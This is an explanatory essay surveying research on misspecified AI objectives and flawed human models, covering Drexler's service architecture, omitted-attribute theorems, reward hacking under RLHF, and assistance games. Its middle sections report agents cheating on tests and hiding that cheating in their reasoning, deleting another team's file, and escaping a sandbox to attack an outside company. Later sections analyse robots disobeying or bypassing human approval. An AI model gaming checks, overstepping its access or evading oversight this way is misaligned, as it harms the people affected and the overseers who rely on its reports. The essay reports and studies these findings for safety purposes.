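Each week, a company might order an AI agent to raise sales by 1%. Each order has a modest target and a deadline. But after 52 weeks sales have risen by about 68%, and nobody has decided whether the agent's methods were acceptable. *Ten years ago, everyone was talking about superintelligence, the singularity* (2019), a review of Drexler's report, describes a related worry of Christiano's. He expects AI services to be better at meeting measurable criteria than at making the world better.

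Drexler would organise AI systems the way institutions organise large projects. Several systems propose competing plans, others criticise the plans, and people choose between them. Specialised systems then carry out the parts of the chosen plan within set budgets, while others monitor the results. In the company's case, someone reviewing the plan could notice that sales were rising because the agent was misleading customers. Drexler thinks the systems are unlikely to collude because they have opposing roles, different training and limited communication.

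In his 2019 report, he was more cautious about whole systems than about single services. He acknowledged that organisations can be drawn towards gathering resources and preserving themselves, and called for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. He also conceded in a heading that services "mitigate but do not solve" the problems of controlling general AI agents.

AI development has since moved partly in Drexler's direction. In his restatement, he argues that systems with many components have become dominant and that most "agentic" workflows organise bounded tasks. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1*, a survey of AI agents in 2026, quotes Anthropic as saying that an agent's task often ends on completion and that developers commonly set a maximum number of steps. But The Decoder defines an agent as a system that designs and carries out its own plan, which combines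 two roles that Drexler wants to separate. A step limit also restricts effort more than harm, since an agent can delete a database in one step.

The components are also less varied than he expected. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett points out that the report came out just before foundation models, large general systems that developers can adapt to almost any task. In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that copies of a single model share the same memories and much the same values, so they might act together like one large agent. Barnett replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was still a bounded service and didn't coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. That was a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023, but it gives little assurance about agents that work in teams and carry information from one task to the next.

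Owen Cotton-Barratt, who is sympathetic to Drexler, notes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (January 2026) that Drexler says little about what happens where people want agents, or about the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can build. A reader complained in the comments that Drexler's writing relies on vague metaphors and doesn't explain mechanisms.

Another commenter on Barnett's post did suggest some mechanisms. Developers could split work into the smallest possible tasks, erase the system's working memory after each one, and have models from different developers check each other's output. This would make it harder for an agent to pursue its own plan across many tasks, but it wouldn't help if the plan came from the company, which could still order another 1% every week.

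## What a slightly wrong fixed target costs

The company that orders another 1% of sales every week presumably doesn't want its agent to mislead customers, but its target leaves that out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a target that omits one thing people care about can make them worse off without limit.

### The omitted-attributes theorem

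In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about L attributes of the world and would always like more of each. The model has these parts:

- a utility function U, which is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- a resource limit, C ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so nobody can have unlimited amounts of everything;
- a floor for each attribute, the lowest level it can reach;
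- a target for the agent, which rises with every attribute on a list but ignores at least one of the L attributes.

The agent changes the world step by step, raising the target's score as high as the resource limit allows. Whenever lowering an attribute that the target ignores would free resources, the agent can raise the score further by doing so. So if it settles in a final state, every ignored attribute has fallen to its floor. This may do little harm if the floors are high.

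**Theorem.** Suppose that for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set. (Roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit unless the state becomes impossible or worth less than u.) Then for every u, every incomplete target and every attribute it ignores, fully optimising the target brings utility down to u or lower if that attribute's floor is low enough.

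*Proof sketch.* Among the states worth at least u, take the one with the highest target score. Compactness guarantees that there is one. If the floor allows it, the agent can lower the ignored attribute further and spend the freed resources on a listed one, which raises the score. But no state worth at least u has a score that high, so the agent must end up in a state worth less than u. ∎

Suppose Alice asks an agent to plan her week. She cares about income, x, and sleep, y, which compete for the same hours, so x + y ≤ 4. Zero means just enough, and a negative number means a shortage. Her utility is

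U = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

so each extra unit of income or sleep adds less than the one before. She tells the agent only to maximise her income. At the start she has plenty of sleep and just enough money.

| Income (the agent's score) | Sleep | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The agent's score improves in every row. Alice gains at first, because she could spare some sleep, but later she loses far more than she gained. Her final utility depends on how low her sleep can fall. If it can't fall below 1, the agent stops at an income of 3 and leaves her with a utility of 1.375, which is better than where she started. If the floor is −10, her utility ends at about −1,022.

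The compactness condition matters too. If Alice's utility were simply x + y, she would always accept a unit of income in exchange for a unit of sleep. Her total would stay at 4 however far the agent went, and the omission would cost her nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler condition that is enough for compactness when utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

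(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

which is how much utility a little more of attribute i adds for the resources it uses. Sensitivity must never rise as people get more of the attribute, and must approach zero. Each extra unit must also use at least some fixed amount of resources. These are ordinary diminishing returns, so the condition isn't exotic.

The theorem doesn't depend on how many attributes are missing, so a target that lists 99 of 100 can fail as badly as one that lists a single attribute. It also doesn't depend on how the agent searches for good states. But it does require the agent to keep optimising, so a bounded task that stopped at an income of 2 would leave Alice better off.

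The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest total is 20, with 5 of each. An agent that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because the agent never gains by pushing diversity below zero, since the square of a negative number also counts towards the limit of 100. The example therefore illustrates the decline in utility described in the theorem, but not the unlimited loss.

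### Letting people revise the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let people replace the target, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough on its own, because a wasteful agent might destroy most of Alice's sleep for a tiny increase in income before she could react. If she wants to guard against the worst case, her best choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

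The result is better if we assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it gives up an unlisted attribute only to gain more of a listed one. People then list the attributes with the highest sensitivities. As long as the agent stays close enough to the current state, every increase in its score also increases their utility. They draw up a new list or stop the agent before it goes too far. In Alice's example, income starts out 16 times as sensitive as sleep, so she lists income. The two sensitivities become equal when she has 2 of each. If she stops the agent there, her utility is 1.5, the highest she can reach.

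People could also make the agent leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. It would then do no harm, but it couldn't help Alice, because she can work more only by sleeping less. In a world with many attributes, people can combine the two methods. They list the most and least sensitive attributes, have the agent hold everything else constant, and keep revising the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state, but the agent has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has told it about, which is the problem of side effects again.

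These results suggest that the danger comes from leaving a target fixed, since an incomplete target can work well for a while. But revising the target works only if people know what they currently care about most, and if the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to respond and lets them make the revision. The agent in the model always allows revision, but a real agent with a fixed target would have a reason to resist it.

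### When the target omits nothing

The theorem doesn't settle whether a complete list of attributes would be safe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that it might not be. They imagine developers who check that an agent's values closely match people's values, then release it to become more and more powerful. They call the agent's target catastrophic if enough optimisation drives the expected value for people down to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and whatever method the agent uses. A target is η-catastrophic if, under the same conditions, enough optimisation drives that value down to η or lower.

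In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the agent each give every state a value from 0 to 1. For example, suppose an agent controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and a crash at 0. If the agent agreed about the three safe settings but valued the crash at 1, it would be right about 75% of the states but would always aim for the crash.

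If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic target can pass any check that allows disagreement about even one state. With 30 switches, developers would have to establish agreement about each of more than a billion states. If people consider some states perfect and assign at least three different values across all states, a catastrophic target has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 99 perfect states out of 1,000, the target would have to be wrong about at least 100 states, or 10% of the total. People who consider many states perfect can therefore tolerate larger errors.

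When states vary continuously, no such check is strict enough. Suppose the developers check that the agent's valuation differs from people's by more than α in less than a fraction β of cases. For every α and β between 0 and 1, however small, Cross and colleagues construct a catastrophic target that passes. They add a very thin spike to people's value function at the state people like least. The spike takes up so little space that the developers would almost never sample it, but a powerful enough agent finds it.

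They also consider an agent that cares about every attribute people care about but trades them off differently. If the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic target of this sort exists exactly when people value some state on the frontier at η or less. A state is on the frontier if nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another.

In Alice's case, suppose neither income nor sleep can fall below −4. An agent that scores 10 for each unit of income and 1 for each unit of sleep still drives her to an income of 8 and sleep of −4, where her utility is −14. The worst possible state, with both at −4, would give her −30, but the agent avoids it because it gives both income and sleep some positive weight. An agent with Alice's own utility function, except that sleep gets a quarter of the proper weight, stops at an income of 3 and sleep of 1. Her utility there is 1.375, only 0.125 below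 the best result. The first agent does much worse because it values extra sleep the same whether she is exhausted or rested.

The results differ both in the error they require and in what follows from it.

| Result | Error in the target | Conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Omits at least one attribute | Compactness, and a low enough floor for an omitted attribute | Every such target brings utility down to any chosen level |
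| Cross and colleagues, finite world | Wrong about one state, or more if some states are perfect | Values from 0 to 1 | Some such target leads to the worst state |
| Cross and colleagues, continuous world | Wrong by more than α in a share of cases below β | Continuous values from 0 to 1 on a bounded space | Some such target leads to the worst state |
| Cross and colleagues, all attributes listed | Wrong trade-offs | Limits on the possible amounts | Some such target brings utility down to that of the worst frontier state |

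Cross and colleagues' result holds with a much smaller error than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and it doesn't require an attribute that can fall without limit. But Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one target that passes the check is catastrophic, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every target that leaves something out. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their thin spike isn't a natural thing for an agent to learn. Trained models tend to learn simple functions, which might make such targets unlikely. Estimating the probability would require a good account of which functions training favours, which the paper doesn't provide.

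Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how hard agents optimise, as well as training them carefully. They recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of actions instead of always choosing the top-ranked one. If 1 in 1,000 of the available actions is disastrous, an agent that picks from the top 10% has at most a 1% chance of choosing a disaster, even if its target ranks the disasters first.

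### Frozen reward models

A frozen reward model can have the same flaw as the railway agent's target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual objective in RLHF as maximising

E[r(x)] − β × KL

Here r(x) is the learned score of output x. KL measures how far training has moved the model's outputs from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution gives each output a probability proportional to

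p(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where p(x) is its probability before training. This is the same rule as the Boltzmann optimiser, one of the optimisation methods that Cross and colleagues describe, and 1/β is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose that before training, a railway controller causes a crash 1% of the time and chooses each of the three safe settings 33% of the time. Its reward model scores the safe settings correctly but gives a crash a score of 1.

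| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Chance of a crash | Average learned score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

At first, training mostly moves the controller from poor but safe settings to good ones, but later it moves the controller from good settings to ones that cause crashes. The learned score keeps rising throughout, so developers who see only that score can't tell when to stop.

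Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in language models in 2022. The penalty helps if developers choose the right β, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Cross and colleagues mention that in 2024 Kwa and others identified conditions under which RLHF is likely to end in catastrophe.

By 2026 developers were also training models against AI judges and automatic checkers, such as tests for computer programs. Wang and colleagues argue that these have the same weakness as reward models, because each reduces a complicated goal to a simple score. A checker that looks only at the final answer may give a sound proof and a fabricated one the same mark. Updating the judge may not help much. Wang and colleagues warn that models and their judges can adapt to each other in ways that preserve the judge's blind spots.

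### Agents that cheat for a score

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers intended. In 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models trained on coding tasks from its production training. Some models learned to cheat on the tests that determined their reward, and those models also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations.

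Other researchers couldn't repeat the study directly, because Anthropic's models and full training process aren't public. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), rebuilt the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The team trained the models on difficult programming problems whose tests they had deliberately left open to three known cheats. In some runs, the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. In others, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described them.

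When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them at most of the settings tried. After training on the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The harm outside the coding tasks was less consistent. Among the document-trained runs that learned to cheat, average misalignment rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one evaluation of whether a model would frame a colleague, where rates reached 65%. The documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before they had practised any cheating, which Anthropic had not found in its own study. The follow-up gives strong evidence that models learn to exploit flawed tests, but weaker evidence that this makes them more misaligned in general.

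Golechha and colleagues also observed that one model trained with the penalty for moving away from the original model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A penalty meant to limit over-optimisation may therefore make cheating harder to notice.

Finished models also cheat. Researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences may not mean much, because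 the confidence intervals can be wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

One of these scenarios closely resembles the omitted-attributes model. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. Its target included free space but not other people's work, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The damage can also reach outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

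### How much is due to badly written tests

Better tests would have prevented some of these failures. Golechha and colleagues deliberately left their tests open to cheating. In one case from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), a configuration mistake had made the task impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to reach the institute's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions.

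Even a careful test checks only some of what people want, which is a general problem with fixed targets. The theorems also assume an agent that fully pursues its target and nothing else, which doesn't describe current models well.

Flawed tests aren't the whole explanation, because models facing the same scenarios cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's rates range from less than 1% to more than 60%. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. AISI concluded that training methods have a large influence. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the same tests, based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

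A model that could raise its score by cheating but doesn't is responding to something other than the score, perhaps what it thinks the user intended. If so, the low rates are some evidence that deference can limit the damage from a bad target. The evidence is indirect because Gray Swan measured what the models did, not why.

Models also cheat when told not to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, they cheated in 33.0% of runs. A prompt that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under prompts that forbade it. The tasks stayed the same, so the drop shows that instructions can partly make up for a flawed target. The remaining cases were also failures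 of deference, because those models violated an explicit instruction.

Catching an error doesn't always end it either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. People may therefore notice a cheat in a team of such agents long before they can get rid of it.

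## What a wrong model of the human costs

A fixed target can fail because its designers left out something people care about. An agent that learns from people may discover what is missing, but it has to interpret what they say and do, and its model of them may be wrong. The heating assistant had this problem when it mistook Alice's dial setting of 25 for the temperature she liked.

### What a robot gains by disobeying

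In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an assistance game in which a person who sometimes makes mistakes orders an action at each step, and a robot either carries it out or does something else. Every action has several features, such as a hotel's price and location. Its value is the sum of its features, weighted by how much the person cares about each. The simulations used 10 actions and 10 features, with random weights. The person ordered each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/β), where β = 2.

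A person with this β is quite unreliable. Given two actions, one worth 2 points more than the other, she would order the better one about 73% of the time. A robot that always obeyed her would lose an average of 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 points per order, compared with a robot that knew her weights.

The robot can estimate those weights from her past orders. Milli and colleagues prove that, if its model of her is correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. Such a robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it obeys less as it learns more, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her. In the simulations, the robot took longer to learn from an erratic person than from a careful one, but it eventually gained more because there were more mistakes to correct.

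This robot trusts its own model of the human more than a single order, just as Neth's hotel assistant had reason to ignore answers that might mislead it. The robot therefore gains by disobeying only if its model is good enough.

### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues also gave robots the wrong list of features. A robot missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still ended up with the full gain.

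Their explanation can be illustrated with three hotels.

| Hotel | Cheapness | Location | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot's model includes cheapness and location but not quietness. Alice orders hotel B because it is quiet. In the model, B scores 0 whatever weights she gives the two features. A scores more than 0 if her weights add up to a positive number, and C does if they add up to a negative number. No weights make B the single best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and books A or C. If the model included quietness, the robot could explain the order by giving quietness a large weight, and it would book B.

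Extra features make the robot more obedient because they give it more ways to make sense of an order. It can later learn to give irrelevant features a weight of zero. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for a robot to detect that features are missing. The method works for a robot that picks the weights, within a size limit, that make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, so if its list of features is complete, it should follow almost every first order. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would have refused too many, that suggests features are missing, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved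 the robot's results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

The same kind of robot also tolerates a wrong estimate of β, which describes how erratic the person is. Changing β multiplies all the robot's estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection because it combines the person's orders with a prior, and β determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

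The check wouldn't help with Alice's thermostat because it detects only orders that don't fit the robot's model. All of her settings fit an assistant's belief that people set the dial to the temperature they want, so the assistant would pass the check and keep overheating the room.

### When no action can correct the robot

Even a robot with the right list of goals can misread a person so badly that she can't correct it in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a block-building game. The human and the robot have already stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. She moves first, and the robot has to infer the shape from her move.

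The robot uses the standard method, which assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would certainly place her block at the side. If she wanted the tall one, she could start with either block, so she would choose the side half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives to the wide shape. After she places a block at the side, Bayes' rule changes this to

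b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot adds its own block at the side only if this is above ½. That requires 4b > 1 + b, so b must be more than ⅓.

| Initial belief in the wide shape | Belief after she places a block at the side | Robot's next block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | On top |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | On top |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | At the side |

Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot is more than two-thirds sure that she wants the tall one. She will get the tall shape whether she places her block at the side or on top. If she places it at the side, the robot puts its own block on top. If she places it on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its own block at the side.

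Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling. Assuming she is more rational doesn't raise it, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake. The limit exists because the best first move for the wide shape is also a perfectly good first move for the tall one. In a longer game, later moves could provide more evidence, but here the robot's next block is the last.

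Their remedy, a robot that treats her move as a deliberate hint, overcomes this limit. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, because even a simple robot would then infer her goal correctly, while starting at the side might mislead it. Suppose b is 0.2 and the simple robot sometimes makes mistakes, with the noise level that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use in their plots. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. A person who wants the tall shape then expects about 1.8 points if she starts on top and 1.3 if she starts at the side. A person who wants the wide shape expects about −0.2 if she starts on top and 0.7 if she starts at the side. The robot that looks for hints can therefore take a block on top to mean "tall" and a block at the side to mean "wide". If she is rational enough to act on these differences, it infers her goal from her first block,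 however wrong its initial belief was.

### Whether people mean to teach

The remedy fails if a person who wants the tall shape places her first block at the side without thinking about how the robot will interpret it, because the robot then builds the wide shape. The table compares this hint-reading robot with a literal robot, which uses the standard method, when both start with b = 0.2.

| People's behaviour | Share who want the wide shape | Literal robot gets it wrong | Hint-reading robot gets it wrong |
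|---|---|---|---|
| They give hints | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| They act as if alone | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| They give hints | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| They act as if alone | 80% | 80% | 10% |

The hint-reading robot does worse only in the second row, where its initial belief is accurate but its assumption about hints is false. If its initial belief is badly wrong, it does better even with people who never think about the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend their method on similar grounds, arguing that a robot that responds strongly to people's actions gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate.

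*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) had argued for the literal robot. It proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot paired with a person who gives hints does at least as well as a hint-reading robot paired with a person who doesn't. The person who gives hints is adapting to the literal robot, so the two do at least as well as the literal robot would with a person who gives none. The literal robot is also the best possible partner for a person who gives none, so the hint-reading robot can't do better with her. This last step assumes that the robot starts with an accurate prior, so the theorem doesn't cover the fourth row of the table.

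Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible sets of rules, and the robots had to guess the rules from a person's path. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others also earned whatever a learner would earn after watching them, so they had a reason to teach.

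The literal robot guessed slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This was perhaps partly because many of them didn't teach the way the robot's model predicted. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the hint-reading robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the mix explained only part of the gap between the simulations and real people, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

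A better description of people won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour more accurately and still be worse for inferring preferences. In their example, three of nine people like cool rooms and six like warm ones. Two of the three open a window, and four of the six turn up the heating. The remaining three people, one who likes cool rooms and two who like warm ones, do nothing.

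In an accurate model, a third of each group does nothing. If the robot uses this model but wrongly assumes that both tastes are equally common, it learns nothing from someone who does nothing and gives each taste a probability of ½. In a less accurate model, two-thirds of the people who like warm rooms do nothing. Under the same assumption, the robot then gives someone who does nothing a ⅔ chance of liking warmth, which happens to be right. The less accurate model gives the nine people's true tastes a combined probability of 4/27, or about 15%, compared with ⅛, or 12.5%, for the accurate one. The accurate model does worse because the error in the other model cancels out the robot's mistake about how common each taste is. Designers who correct only one of two errors can therefore make the agent's inferences worse.

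### Which human models tolerate error

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University study more generally how far people can depart from a human model before an agent draws the wrong conclusions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate compare three common models of human behaviour and assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

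| Human model | Errors it tolerates if the agent only needs to find the best policy | Errors it tolerates if the agent must rank every policy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | None | None |
| People choose better actions more often (Boltzmann rationality) | Many, as long as people choose the best actions most often | Only a wrong estimate of how erratic people are |
| People seek reward but also value acting randomly (maximal causal entropy) | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong estimate of how much they value randomness |

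The second model is the noisy-choice model that Milli and colleagues used. It tolerates many kinds of irrational behaviour, but it fails with Alice's thermostat because the setting she chooses most often isn't the best one for her.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less people value later rewards) or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error of this kind can do a lot of harm, though they had earlier presumed it would do little. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if the functions rank all policies alike, to 1, if the functions rank them in opposite order. No model of these types can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount rate.

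Suppose the robot thinks Alice values a reward one step later at 91% of its present value, when the true figure is 90%. It might learn a reward function that gives her 910 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. At 91%, the two cancel out (910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0), so this function fits her behaviour as well as one that ignores the kitchen. But at her true rate, each visit is worth 910 − 900 = 10 points. A robot that planned with the learned function and the true rate would keep sending her to the kitchen.

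A robot with a bias toward simple explanations would probably never learn anything so odd. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that designers might avoid some of these results by limiting which reward functions the robot considers, as long as the true one is still among them.

Another of their theorems implies that, for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, a tiny error about behaviour can lead the robot to infer almost the opposite of what the person wants. This can happen when she is nearly indifferent, in which case the mistake does little harm. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee and someone who slightly prefers coffee to tea both choose almost at random, so the robot can easily confuse them. The distance measure counts this as a complete reversal, but neither person would lose much from getting the wrong drink.

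Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find a worst case in which a tiny error in the human model leads to a huge error in the inferred reward, but it requires a person who behaves strangely in exactly the situations the robot observed. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

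Here D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she gets into, and c is larger when her behaviour gives clearer evidence about the reward. Halving D halves the upper bound on the error in the reward.

The main condition is roughly that making something more rewarding never turns people away from it and then back again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including with data from real players. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine the main condition, and that their proof also assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

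The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that a slightly wrong model doesn't guarantee a good inference, and Hong and colleagues show that it may often produce one anyway. But a small average error is a hard condition to meet, because people make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can see only a few steps ahead in a grid. She heads for the reward at the bottom because the better one at the top is out of her sight. A robot that assumes she sees the whole grid concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In the paper's experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

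### People who are still learning what they like

Alice may not know her own preferences yet. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated a person who chooses among four options for 50 rounds. Each option gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a probability she has to learn. The assistant sees which option she chooses and can replace it with another, but only she sees the reward.

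The researchers simulated five ways she might learn. They trained an assistant for each, plus one that assumes she already knows what she likes and that her only mistakes are occasional and random. The table shows the change in her total reward compared with having no assistant.

| How she learns | Assistant with the correct model | Assistant that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually chooses the option with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
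| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chooses each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Uses a nearly optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, help from a robot that assumed the person already knew what she liked was worse than no help. In a separate test, for three of the five learners, the same wrong assumption gave the person's true preferences a lower probability after five choices than before the robot had observed anything.

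The learners who did best on their own weren't the easiest to help. A learner who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure does badly alone, but her next choice always shows the assistant whether the last one succeeded. With the right assistant, she did almost as well as the best unaided learner.

An assistant trained for the learner in the first row also helped the learners in the next three, though usually less than the correct model would have. But an assistant trained for the nearly optimal learner made things worse for most of the others. The people were all simulated, so the results don't show which learning model would suit real users.

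An assistant can also prevent someone from discovering what she likes. Suppose Alice knows a café that is good half the time. A new restaurant is good 80% of the time, but her first meal there is bad. If she judges places only by their record, she will ask for the café every time. An assistant that books whatever she asks for most often will keep booking the café, and neither of them will find out that the restaurant is better. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this can get stuck permanently. An assistant that accounted for the fact that she was still learning could take her back to the restaurant a few times and then watch what she chose. In their experiments, trained assistants that could either act or leave the choice to the human learned to do much the same.

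### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A well-meaning agent can have a reason to bypass a person even if she is perfectly rational and its model of her is correct. The original off-switch theorem assumes that she knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, Alice wants to delete some files, and her assistant has obtained code to do it. The code is either old or new, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with all four combinations equally likely. Alice can see only the operating system version, and the assistant can see only the code.

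| Alice's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Suppose the assistant always asks before running it. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so Alice says no. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The two do best when the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, while Alice still says yes only on version 2.0. This earns an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses her whenever the code is old, even though she would refuse half the time. Alice knows that her assistant asks only about new code, so when it asks, she can infer that the code is new.

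Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, or if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. In the file example, the assistant could tell her whether the code was old or new. She would then approve only the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

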